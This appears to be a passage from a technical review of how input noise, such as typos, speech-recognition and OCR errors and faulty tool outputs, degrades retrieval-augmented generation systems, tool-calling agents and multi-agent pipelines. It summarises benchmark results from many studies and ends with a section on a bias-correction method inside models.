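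These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.4 means that changes in recall account for about 16% of the variation in how the answers changed. Some answers stay correct after a failed search because the generator can produce them without the passages, and others change even though the retriever returned the same passages. The very low correlations for generators given the correct passages would also be expected if their answers seldom changed, since a measure that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with another. Such stable answers would still support the conclusion that the retriever is the weaker part under typos.

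Whether the retriever or the generator is the weaker part can depend on the kind of noise. When BioASQ questions contained redundant wording, the effect on a system using BGE as the retriever and Llama as the generator had a correlation of 0.35 with the effect on Llama and only 0.05 with the effect on BGE. BGE found nearly as many relevant passages as with the clean questions, but the redundant wording seems to have made Llama's answers worse.

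### Systems that write their own searches

A system could avoid some of this harm by having a language model correct the question before searching. In adaptive RAG, the model can do this because it decides when to search and writes the search queries itself. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that spelling errors still lowered accuracy. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model used with a keyword retriever, fell from 63.4% to 50.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts.

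The noise was heavy. In one example, "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri" became "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", with five words damaged but the film's name intact. When Jang and colleagues used Contriever instead of the keyword retriever, noise reduced accuracy from 59.2% to 45.8%. This was a loss of 23% of the clean score, compared with 20% for the keyword system, so keyword search again had at most a slight advantage.

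Part of the loss came from models skipping searches they needed, which happened in up to 9.4% of cases when questions were misspelled. When models did search, their queries could drift away from the question. One volunteer rewrote a question about which of two films had the older director, and typed the title "Harvest: 3,000 Years" as "Harvest: 3,000 Yearst". The model's first two searches were almost the same as for the original question. By the fourth, it was searching for a "korean movie director", although the question didn't mention Korea, and it found none of the passages it needed. The volunteer had also rephrased the question, so the typo may not have been the cause, but the example shows how a small early difference can grow over several rounds of search.

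### Errors that look like ordinary text

When speech recognisers make mistakes, they usually write real words, such as "medal" for "metal", so the mistakes are hard to spot. In an example from *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025), a method designed to correct recognition errors left "die" unchanged in the search "how can i die my hair". In *Speech-based Person Retrieval* (2026), people describe someone aloud and the system looks for a matching photograph. The faulty transcripts are still grammatical, and the system matches them to the wrong person.

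Scanning software produces non-words, such as "Bürgermeistet" for the German "Bürgermeister" (mayor). It can also misread a digit, join two columns in the wrong order, or miss the line crossing out a deleted phrase. These errors can make the text wrong even when every word is spelled correctly.

Speech recognition errors also tend to affect different words than random typos do. A program that adds typos to randomly chosen words is as likely to damage "which" as the name of a film. A speech recogniser seldom gets "which" wrong, but it has trouble with rare names, and the name is often the only part of the question that identifies the right document.

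### Spoken questions with the right passage

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) used no retriever and always supplied the correct passage. They turned 1,500 Korean questions into synthetic speech, mixed in background noise at seven levels, and transcribed the result with the speech recogniser Whisper. Four language models then answered from the transcript and the clean passage. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100; F1 gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. The percentages are the share of characters that Whisper got wrong.

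| Model | Original text | 3% | 11% | 26% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 81.3 | 76.1 | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 66.3 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 55.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9 | 84.1 | 79.9 | 71.0 | 58.0 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 87.0 | 86.3 | 80.8 | 71.8 | 58.6 |

With 11% of the characters wrong, the models lost only 6 to 7% of their scores. A passage from an encyclopedia usually has a limited number of plausible answers, so even a damaged question can point to the right one. All four models lost similar shares of their scores at each noise level up to 26%, although their clean scores differed by up to 21 points. Jung and Choi take this as a sign that the recogniser limits the system, because a stronger language model can't restore information missing from the transcript.

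A single wrong character can change the meaning of a Korean question, because each character is a syllable and many words contain syllables with meanings of their own. In one example, translated into English, a question about the calendar of the "Qing dynasty" became one about the "first dynasty". Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.7 on them, compared with 81.9 on the original questions. However, they don't report its score on the correct versions of those 1,206 questions. Whisper may be more likely to mistranscribe questions with rare names, which could also be harder to answer when spelled correctly.

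Warning the models about errors didn't help. Jung and Choi told them that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain mistakes, and asked them to infer the original intent. Averaged over the noisy conditions, this changed the scores of the two 32-billion-parameter models by less than a point and lowered SOLAR's by 3.7. A similar instruction had helped models with invisible characters, but that prompt could specify exactly what to remove, whereas a general warning about mistakes doesn't identify which words are wrong.

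Speech contains clues that a transcript leaves out. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which processes audio directly, scored 85.0 on speech without added noise and 63.0 at the heaviest noise level. A pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the speech for the related Qwen2.5-7B fell from 81.3 to 51.8. The audio model therefore lost 26% of its score, compared with 36% for the pipeline. Audio models make other mistakes, however. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), one correctly identified what a speaker wanted to do but wrote "rock" where the speaker had said "rap", while a pipeline with a correct transcript got the word right.

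### Spoken questions that the system has to look up

Recognition errors do more damage when the system has to find the passage itself. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) had synthetic voices with four English accents read 3,000 questions that require facts from several documents. Whisper transcribed the questions, and four RAG systems answered them, all using GPT-4o-mini to generate answers. The simplest system ran one vector search. The most elaborate searched up to three times and also used a graph that linked documents mentioning the same names. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for these two systems on clean text and on the Nigerian-accented voice, which Whisper transcribed least accurately.

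| Questions | Wrong words | System | Clean text | Speech | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.5% | simple | 61.7 | 51.3 | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 14.5% | elaborate | 73.0 | 58.8 | 19% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.1% | simple | 46.8 | 33.1 | 29% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.1% | elaborate | 64.5 | 45.0 | 30% |
| MuSiQue | 7.9% | simple | 28.2 | 23.9 | 15% |
| MuSiQue | 7.9% | elaborate | 38.1 | 30.9 | 19% |

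In Bao's comparison, recognition errors cost the elaborate retrieval system 36 to 67% more points than the simple one. Bao concludes that elaborate retrieval amplifies these errors, but most of the difference comes from the elaborate system's higher starting score. As a share of the clean score, its losses were only 1 to 4 percentage points larger, and it still answered the spoken questions better than the simple system.

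Repeated searching can help or harm. One extra round cut the simple system's loss on HotpotQA from 10.4 to 9.6 points, since a retrieved passage may contain the correct form of a name for the model to use in its next search. By the third round, the loss had grown to 11.5 points. In one case, Whisper turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay". The graph-based system without repeated searching got partial credit, apparently because "Vijay" was intact. The system that combined the graph with repeated searching used "Honourable Peter Vijay" as its search target and failed completely.

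Damaged names were the most common problem in all four systems. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a program found a damaged name in 87 to 96% of the questions that a system answered correctly from clean text but not from speech. Damaged names seem to be much less common in transcripts in general. In a separate check on real Nigerian-accented speech, Whisper got a name wrong in 52% of the recordings that contained one, and Bao reports a comparable rate for the synthetic speech.

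Such errors are hard to correct afterwards. Bao searched with up to five different Whisper transcripts of each question, but this recovered at most 2.5% of the lost points, because Whisper tended to get the same name wrong each time. Replacing names with similar-sounding ones from the document collection recovered at most 11%.

The synthetic voices probably make the problem look smaller than it is. Whisper got 28.9% of the words wrong in the real recordings and 17.1% in the synthetic questions, though the real recordings were general speech rather than questions to a search system. Losses can also be smaller when there is less to confuse. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), which studies spoken questions about computer code, recognition errors lowered the share of searches with the right code in the top five results from 92% to 87%.

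### Scanned documents

When documents are scanned, the noise is usually in the documents rather than the question. A scanning error can stop the retriever from finding a page, and even if it finds the page, the generator has to work from the damaged text.

Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, tested only the reading step. They gave six language models paragraphs from old newspapers and books, either as transcribed by scanning software or after correction, and asked about 60,000 questions in English, French and German. In the uncorrected English paragraphs, about 10% of the characters and 26% of the words were wrong. With these errors, the share of English answers that contained the reference answer fell by between 8% (Gemma-2-27B, from 53.2% to 49.2%) and 15% (Qwen2.5-7B, from 57.4% to 48.7%). In French it fell by about a fifth for every model, although the French text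 had fewer errors.

Some of this loss comes from copying. If a mayor's title is scanned as "Bürgermeistet" and the model repeats the error, the answer doesn't match the reference even though the model found the right person. A measure that compares the meaning of the two answers fell by only 2 to 5% in English. The much larger German losses, around 60%, are hard to trust. Native speakers rated the correctness of the German reference answers at 1.6 out of 5, and no model gave the reference answer to more than 18% of the questions even with the corrected text.

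Having Gemma-2-27B correct the text first had mixed results on 513 of the English questions. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, but the share that contained it fell from 46.2% to 43.1%, so the corrections probably removed some facts as well as some errors.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, tested reading and retrieval together. Their benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 page images from textbooks, contracts, financial reports and other documents. They transcribed the pages with several tools and measured how much of the relevant text the retriever returned, how well a generator answered when given the right page, and how well the whole system answered. The scores are averages over two retrievers and two small generators.

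| Transcription | Retrieval | Generation | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by people | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

With the best tool, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, retrieval and generation each lost about 15% and the whole system lost 14%. If the two losses had been independent, they would have compounded to roughly 28%. They probably overlapped, because a badly transcribed passage is hard both to find and to read, so the same questions failed at both steps. The same kind of overlap made the 1994 speech translation system more reliable than one would expect from its parts. The comparison is rough because the retrieval and generation scores are on different scales.

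The retrieval score also depends on transcription quality, because it measures how much of the correct text appears in the results. It falls when the retriever finds the right page but the transcription is poor. That may be why Marker scored 6.5 points higher than MinerU on retrieval but slightly lower overall.

Misread letters caused only a small part of the loss. When MinerU's transcription replaced the checked one, the system's score fell from 45.0 to 41.4 on questions about plain text. On questions about charts, it fell from 32.9 to 9.3, because MinerU can't transcribe charts. So a large part of the loss comes from content that never reached the collection, which a more noise-tolerant retriever or generator could not recover.

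Zhang and colleagues also added errors to the document collection. Errors in the content, which they produced by running the transcription tools on degraded images, cut the scores of most retrievers and generators by nearly half at the heaviest level. Keyword and vector search both declined steadily. Formatting changes, such as extra bold or spacing commands, hardly affected questions about plain text, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts they lowered retrieval scores by up to 12.7% and a small generator's scores by up to 9.1%. Qwen2-72B answered correctly despite errors more often than the 7-billion-parameter version, by 9.4 percentage points with formatting errors but only 3.5 with content errors.

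### When the generator can compensate

The retriever usually limits how well these systems handle typos. For speech and scanned pages, the limit is usually the transcription, often because its errors make the search fail. The generator is seldom the limit, and it can make up for noise if the right passage reaches it and still contains the facts it needs.

In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, a passage with the correct answer and added other passages with random spelling errors. In this favourable case, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points in both models. Most of the drop came from StrategyQA, a set of questions that need unstated common-sense steps, where the models lost 10 and 12 points. When the added passages stated false facts in clean prose, accuracy fell by 41 and 53 points. The questions were multiple choice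 and listed false answers among the options, which may have made the false passages more likely to mislead the models, but the difference is still very large. Misspelled text is mostly harmless next to a good passage, but a retriever or recogniser that makes a mistake often supplies something closer to well-written text that contradicts the passage.

In research on RAG, "random noise" often means whole documents unrelated to the question, rather than errors in the text. Wu and colleagues found that such documents did no harm on average and raised Llama's accuracy by 2.2 points. An earlier study had reported gains of up to about 35% from adding random documents. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) examines how far that earlier result depends on the experimental settings and the older models used.

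Irrelevant text makes answers worse when it replaces the right passage. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a program to replace some of the retrieved passages with random ones. As the replacement rate rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with a relevant passage among the results fell from 71.1% to 56.1%, and the F1 score of the answers fell from 54.8 to 44.2. Each point lost in retrieval lowered the F1 score by about 0.7 points. In the two-stage calculation for a retriever and a generator, that figure corresponds to the difference between the generator's accuracy with and without the right document, so these generators could seldom answer correctly without it.

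For scanned pages, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) show in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* which kinds of damage a strong generator can handle. They transcribed 570 difficult business and historical documents with ten tools, then used the same retriever and GPT-5 to answer questions from every transcription. Accuracy depended heavily on the transcription tool. On old books, it ranged from 8.6% with GPT-4o's transcription to 83.5% with Hunyuan-OCR's. Replacing the retriever left the overall pattern much the same.

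GPT-5 handled watermarks and busy backgrounds well. On pages with watermarks, the tools' average transcription score was about 80%, and the system kept 90% of the accuracy it had with a perfect transcription. This kind of damage is scattered, so the model can usually infer a garbled word from the rest of the sentence. The next table covers document types where this didn't work. It gives the change, in percentage points, when a perfect transcription is replaced with one from PaddleOCR-VL, the tool with the highest average transcription score.

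| Documents | Evidence retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide pages | −21.8 | −20.2 |
| Very long pages | −21.7 | −21.9 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables that continue on another page | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Formatting that carries meaning | −10.6 | −41.2 |

For very wide and very long pages, answers got worse by about as much as retrieval did, so missing evidence can explain the whole loss. For the other three types, answers got worse by much more than retrieval did. The retriever often found the right passage, but the transcription had put the columns in the wrong order, broken up the table or dropped the formatting, and GPT-5 could not reconstruct the original.

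The figure for formatting needs some caution because people wrote those questions to ask about underlined, bold or coloured text. But formatting can matter for ordinary questions too. In one contract in the study, a delivery deadline of "ninety (90)" days was crossed out and replaced with "sixty (60)". The transcription got every character right but lost the strikethrough, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". When asked about the terms, the system failed to identify which deadline applied and attributed the confusion to a drafting error in the contract.

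## Agents that call tools and pass work to each other

An agent that misreads a contract can act on the mistake, for instance by booking a delivery for the wrong day. An agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step the model writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which names a program to run and supplies its inputs, called arguments. A control program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The action at step *t* is therefore

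*a*ₜ = *f*(*x*, *a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the user's request, the other *a*'s are the agent's earlier actions and the *r*'s are the tools' results. Noise can enter through all three. The request may contain typos or recognition errors, a tool may return incomplete or false data, and the agent may have made a mistake in an earlier step. Unless something corrects or removes the error, it remains part of the model's input until the run ends.

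### From a misheard number to a wrong action

Suppose a customer phones a shop to cancel order 7315, and the speech recogniser writes 7350.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 7350 | One desk lamp, due on Friday |
| 2 | Cancel order 7350 | Success |
| 3 | Refund order 7350 | Success |
| 4 | Email the buyer of order 7350 | Success |

Every call is valid, and steps 2 to 4 follow correctly from step 1, so a program that compared each step with the one before would find nothing wrong. The agent could still catch the error by asking the caller about the desk lamp, or by comparing the caller's name with the name on the order. If no order had the number 7350, the lookup would fail and the agent would have a reason to ask again. Such errors are therefore easier to catch when only a few of the possible numbers belong to real orders.

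In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (ASR is automatic speech recognition), Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how much a single wrong word affects a tool call. They changed one word at a time in the same 210 requests and checked whether Qwen2.5-7B still produced the call that the original request required. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Changed word | Fall in accuracy |
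|---|---|
| Ordinary word that doesn't affect the call | 1.4 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Other argument value | 9.5 |
| Word that determines which tool to call | 12.4 |
| Name | 17.1 |
| Number | 21.9 |
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 |

All these changes would seem equally serious if judged by a count of wrong words. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. The changes spoiled 216 correct calls, of which 103 still had the right tool but a wrong value, like the call for order 7350, and only 6 were malformed.

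The loss for numbers is smaller than one might expect, since a model that copies a wrong number into its call should fail every time. Many of the changes may have been ones a model can undo, such as "two" becoming "to". But in the paper's own example, "Set the temperature to 22" becomes "Set the temperature to 32", and nothing in the new sentence shows that the number is wrong.

With real recognition errors, accuracy over 594 requests fell from 82.3% to between 71.9% and 74.9%, depending on the recogniser, although only 6 to 8% of the words were wrong. *τ-Voice* (2026) found that voice agents in customer-service calls most commonly made transcription errors while confirming a customer's identity, when the customer spells out a name or email address. A failure at this early step can block everything that follows. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), voice systems that correctly transcribed less than 70%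 of the key names and codes completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others, though the systems may have differed in other ways too.

### Plain typos in the request

Few tests put ordinary typos into agent tasks. Most vary the wording instead. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) paraphrases and reorders instructions and adds irrelevant context, while *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses five paraphrases of each task and changes the format of the tools.

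*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of typos on 21 models, using 199 single-request tasks. GPT-4o-mini added two to four typos to each request, as in "Find teh type of gene mutaiton", and was instructed to leave numbers, dates, names and technical terms unchanged. Every model lost accuracy, with drops ranging from 3.0 to 13.1 points and averaging 7.7. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 70.9% to 61.8%. The paper reports a loss of less than 5% for the category of noise that includes typos, but that figure averages them with three kinds of paraphrase, which did little harm to most models.

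The margin of error for each model was about 9 points, and only five of the 21 models lost more than that. These margins are probably too wide, because they appear to be calculated as if the clean and misspelled requests were unrelated samples, when both cover the same tasks. All 21 models got worse, which is unlikely to happen by chance, although they all faced the same typos and so don't count as 21 separate tests.

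The loss is larger than one might expect, given that the typos mostly spared names and numbers. Models copying typos into their tool calls may explain part of it. In one request, GPT-4o-mini misspelled two names as "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", against its instructions. A model that copies such a name into its tool call produces a wrong argument. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, models similarly copied split words into their code. Zhou and colleagues also cite a bug report about an agent that copied a user's typo into the name of a tool. No tool had that name, and the program crashed.

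A test with one request per task can't measure whether an agent would notice its mistake later. Almost no one seems to have studied how random typos affect long agent runs.

### Difficult users and faulty tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on longer tasks, but with other kinds of noise. From logs of people using agents, they identified five kinds of user noise: ambiguous requests, contradictory requests, irrelevant information, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of what the agent knows. They also identified five kinds of tool noise: failed calls, incomplete results, false results, misleading content, and irrelevant content.

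A language model wrote the noise, following a prompt θ. The researchers revised this prompt repeatedly to find

θ* = the prompt that lowers a reference agent's score most while the task stays solvable.

The study used a strong model as the reference agent, giving OpenAI's o3 as the example, and then used the same prompt for every model. Requiring tasks to stay solvable serves the same purpose as preserving the meaning of a question.

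One of their benchmarks was τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to resolve the customer's problem. The table gives success rates for some of the models, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
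| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

GPT-5.2 lost 11% of its score to user noise and 25% to tool noise. Across all the benchmarks and both kinds of noise, the models lost 20.8% on average.

Wang, Chen and colleagues explain that a model can often repair an unclear request from its knowledge of language, but has no other evidence when a tool misreports the state of the world. For example, if the tool's output omits whether a parcel has left the warehouse, the model can't work it out from knowledge of language. The gap between the effects of tool noise and user noise depends on the benchmark. On τ²-bench, the models lost an average of about 22 points to tool noise and 7 to user noise. On VitaBench, which simulates everyday services such as deliveries, they lost about 10 to tool noise and 8 to user noise.

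*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found that noisy tool output did the most harm. It tested seven models on 15,456 single tool calls, with noise added at different stages of the call. It traced each failure to its earliest cause, because a wrong argument may result from choosing the wrong tool. Its user noise, like that of AgentNoiseBench, consists of indirect, vague or conflicting wording rather than typos.

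For most of the models that Wang, Chen and colleagues examined, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise at the start or the end. They suggest that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left by the end, but in the middle it treats new information as reliable. They also measured the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many continuations. User noise raised entropy at the first step, while tool noise kept it high from the middle of the run onwards. This is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show that the higher entropy caused the failures.

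They conclude that reasoning models are less robust than others in most scenarios, but in their τ²-bench tests with tool noise, five of the seven models run both with and without reasoning lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning on. The exceptions were the two Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22% of its score with reasoning and 32% without.

AgentNoiseBench provides little evidence about how agents cope with random noise. It contains no typing errors as such, and the researchers optimised the prompt to harm agents' performance, so contradictions and tool faults that arise by chance would probably reduce performance less. The optimisation may not have found weaknesses specific to o3, though, since user noise lowered o3's score by only 2 points, less than for most of the other models.

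### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's mistake can harm later steps by giving them wrong information, as when the agent refunds the wrong order. The mistake might also make the model more likely to make new ones, an effect that the formula for a chain of steps doesn't include.

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total experiment to separate these effects. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if a model has written 40 instead of 38 and the next word is worth 7, an answer of 47 counts as correct.

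Accuracy per step still fell as the runs got longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at the 100th turn. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

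Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at the 100th turn when their history was correct, but got steadily worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn to predict likely continuations, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

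With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at the 100th turn whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that they worked out each step afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

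None of this would help the customer with order 7315. The system can't delete the order number from the history because the agent needs it, and if the agent has the number as 7350, it will work on the wrong order however carefully it reasons.

The running total is also an artificial task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count in runs where they would have failed to keep a running total, probably because the count only went up by one at each step. Sinha and colleagues did find that earlier errors led to further errors in more realistic tests, including simulated web shopping. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with realistic tools, found that most models succeeded less often in runs with more tool-call errors, and that this link was strongest for GPT-5. However, difficult tasks could cause both the errors and the failures.

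### Recovery within a run

An agent can try to recover from an error by repeating a failed call, asking the user a question or looking something up again. Zhou and colleagues tested recovery by making each model's first tool call fail with an error message, such as a timeout, and giving the model another turn. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average, and by 27.6 for o4-mini. In a model with 3 billion parameters, 47% of the failures came from making no second call and 53% from making a wrong one. The scoring is sometimes harsh. If a tool rejects the agent's credentials, telling the user may be as sensible as trying again, but it counted as a failure.

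Timeouts did far less harm in the tax pipeline that Santos tested, where the control program rather than the model decided to try again.

In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) studied errors that, unlike an error returned by a tool, don't alert the agent to the problem. A voice agent phones a customer to fill in a missing value in a record, such as a name, an email address or a code, and the value has to be exactly right. An agent that communicated by text passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty came from speech. The table gives results for three voice systems, in percent.

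| | GPT-Realtime-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Grok Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First values that were wrong | 69 | 65 | 42 |
| Wrong values the agent checked | 66 | 64 | 94 |
| Correct values the agent checked | 50 | 50 | 96 |
| Checked errors the agent repaired | 27 | 37 | 24 |

GPT and Gemini checked wrong values somewhat more often than correct ones, so they could sometimes detect a possible mishearing. Grok checked nearly every value. Even after checking a wrong value, the agents usually failed to correct it, often repeating it or inventing a new one. Checks fixed only about 18 to 24% of the wrong values, calculated by multiplying the checking rate by the repair rate. The simulated caller was unusually helpful, spelling accurately on request and correcting every mistake the agent read back. But many of the values were deliberately hard, such as rare medicines and invented product names,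 so ordinary calls should go better.

Agents that both read a value back and asked for its spelling repaired 35% of their errors, compared with 10% for those that did neither. This comparison may understate the benefit of checking, because the agents chose when to check and probably did so more often in difficult cases.

Calls that covered several values were more likely to contain an error. With three values per call, the agents got 75% of the values right but only 53% of the calls entirely right. If the errors had been independent, only 42% of the calls would have been entirely right, so the errors tended to fall in the same calls, as in the 1994 translation system. When the system validated each value before the next and let the agent retry, the success rate for calls with several values rose from 64% to 82%. A real system can validate a value this way only if it has something to check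 it against, such as an existing customer record.

Without such outside information, having a model review its own work may not help. *The Horizon Gap* reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning this way, and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at finding. If the hypothesis is right, self-review could become less useful as models improve.

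### One faulty agent in a group

Some systems divide a task among several agents, so one agent's mistake becomes another's input. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six such systems, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or altered its messages directly. By default, they put errors into 20% of the lines or sentences of every message. These errors were deliberate and much more severe than an occasional typo.

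The average loss depended on how the agents worked together.

| Structure | How the agents work together | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat | The agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent judges the others' work | 5.5 |

An agent that sees several answers to the same question can reject a bad one, whereas an agent in a linear chain often has only one version to work from. The exact loss for the hierarchical systems is uncertain, since the paper's conclusion gives 9.2% and 12.1% for the two ways of introducing errors, but the ranking was the same for both methods and both models. Differences between the tasks may have exaggerated the advantage of the hierarchical systems, because one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, the most fragile task. The average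 loss was 22.6 points for programming, compared with 9.9 for mathematics and 4.7 for translation. In one linear system of an analyst, a coder and a tester, altered messages reduced programming accuracy from 76.2% to 40.9%.

Other agents caught some of the errors, especially the obvious ones. Most systems coped better with syntax errors than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three systems, raising the share of lines with errors from 40% to 60% improved the results, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

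Adding an error could improve the final answer. In one case, the experimenters added a mistake to a program for calculating Fibonacci numbers that already contained one. A second agent pointed out only the added mistake, but the first agent fixed both when it rewrote the code. In a system where two agents debate and a third judges, injected errors raised the system's score on text evaluation by up to 12.1%.

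The agents were worse at catching errors that came with a plausible explanation. They noticed a bug in one piece of code but accepted the same code when a comment said the bug had been corrected. Errors also did more harm when they came from an agent that assigned work to others. In a simulated software company, a faulty engineer reduced the programming score to 26.8, and a faulty product manager reduced it to 22.0. An engineer given the wrong specification can write code that meets it perfectly, just as the shop's agent carried out every step correctly for order 7350.

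## What happens to the system when one component is made more robust

An engineer can test whether a system inherits a component's robustness by making that component more robust, leaving the rest of the system unchanged, and measuring end-to-end accuracy again. If accuracy on noisy input rises, the system has inherited at least some of the improvement. If it doesn't, the main weakness may lie elsewhere, or another component may have depended on the old behaviour. The engineer also has to measure accuracy on clean input, because many changes that help with noisy input lower it.

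### Correcting a shift inside the model

Noise can scatter a model's internal values, raising some and lowering others, or it can push them in the same direction on average. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call the consistent push perturbation-induced bias. For an internal value *M*, which the model calculates from a list of numbers *x*, and random noise δ added to that list, they define

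bias at *x* = average over δ of (*M*(*x* + δ) − *M*(*x*)).

Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever a score is above 0. On clean text, questions whose correct answer is yes score 1, and questions whose correct answer is no score −3. If typos lower every score by 2, the model gets the yes-questions wrong because they now score −1. Adding 2 to every score fixes this. But if typos lower the yes-questions to −1 and raise the no-questions to 1, adding the same number to every score can't correct both groups, because the no-questions would still score higher.

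Zhou and colleagues also limit how far the value can move. With probability at least 1 − φ, it moves by no more than

ε = *C* + *c*γ√(2*n* ln(2*m*/φ))

for every input in a given set.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | largest change in *M* that the bound allows |
| *C* | upper limit on the size of the bias for any input in the set |
| *c* | largest change that noise can make to one number in *x* |
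| γ | largest change in *M* per unit of distance between two inputs |
| *n* | how many numbers *x* contains |
| *m* | how many inputs the set contains |
| φ | accepted probability that the bound fails |

*C* accounts for the consistent shift, and the rest of the formula for the scatter around it. Changing the noise in one number can change *M* by at most 2*c*γ. If the noise in each number is independent, then by McDiarmid's inequality *M* differs from its average by ξ or more with probability at most 2 exp(−ξ²/(2*nc*²γ²)). Multiplying this by *m* bounds the probability that *M* differs by that much for at least one input. Setting the result equal to φ and solving for ξ gives the term after *C*.

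The formula is of little use as a numerical guarantee if distance is Euclidean. Noise of at most *c* in each of *n* numbers has a length of at most *c*√*n*, so *M* cannot move by more than *c*γ√*n*. The scatter term alone is always larger than that, and about four times as large for 70 inputs and φ = 0.05. A second version of the bound, ε = *C* + √(*Vm*/φ), replaces the scatter term with one based on *V*, the largest variance of the change in *M*. This version makes the role of bias clearer, because *C* would remain even if the scatter were zero.

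The repair subtracts an estimate of the shift. The estimate can be constant or vary with the model's internal state. To fit the varying kind, the researchers needed pairs of clean and noisy prompts but not the correct answers, and the correction adds almost no computation. They tested the correction on three open models, using classification tasks on which noise had lowered accuracy. The noise consisted of keyboard typos, invisible or lookalike characters, and stray markup. The table gives average results for the varying correction, in percent. The two loss columns give losses as a share of accuracy on clean text.

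| Model | Lost to noise | Share of that loss recovered | Lost on clean text after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3 | 66.4 | 16.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 26.9 | 51.1 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 | 55.2 | 1.1 |

For Llama, the correction recovers two thirds of the accuracy lost to noise. This raises accuracy on noisy text by about 14%, but the correction also lowers accuracy on clean text by 16%. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about half of the prompts are noisy. This is a rough estimate because the figures are averages over several tasks. An extra penalty in the fitting procedure can limit the harm to clean text, and some settings eliminated that harm in one task.

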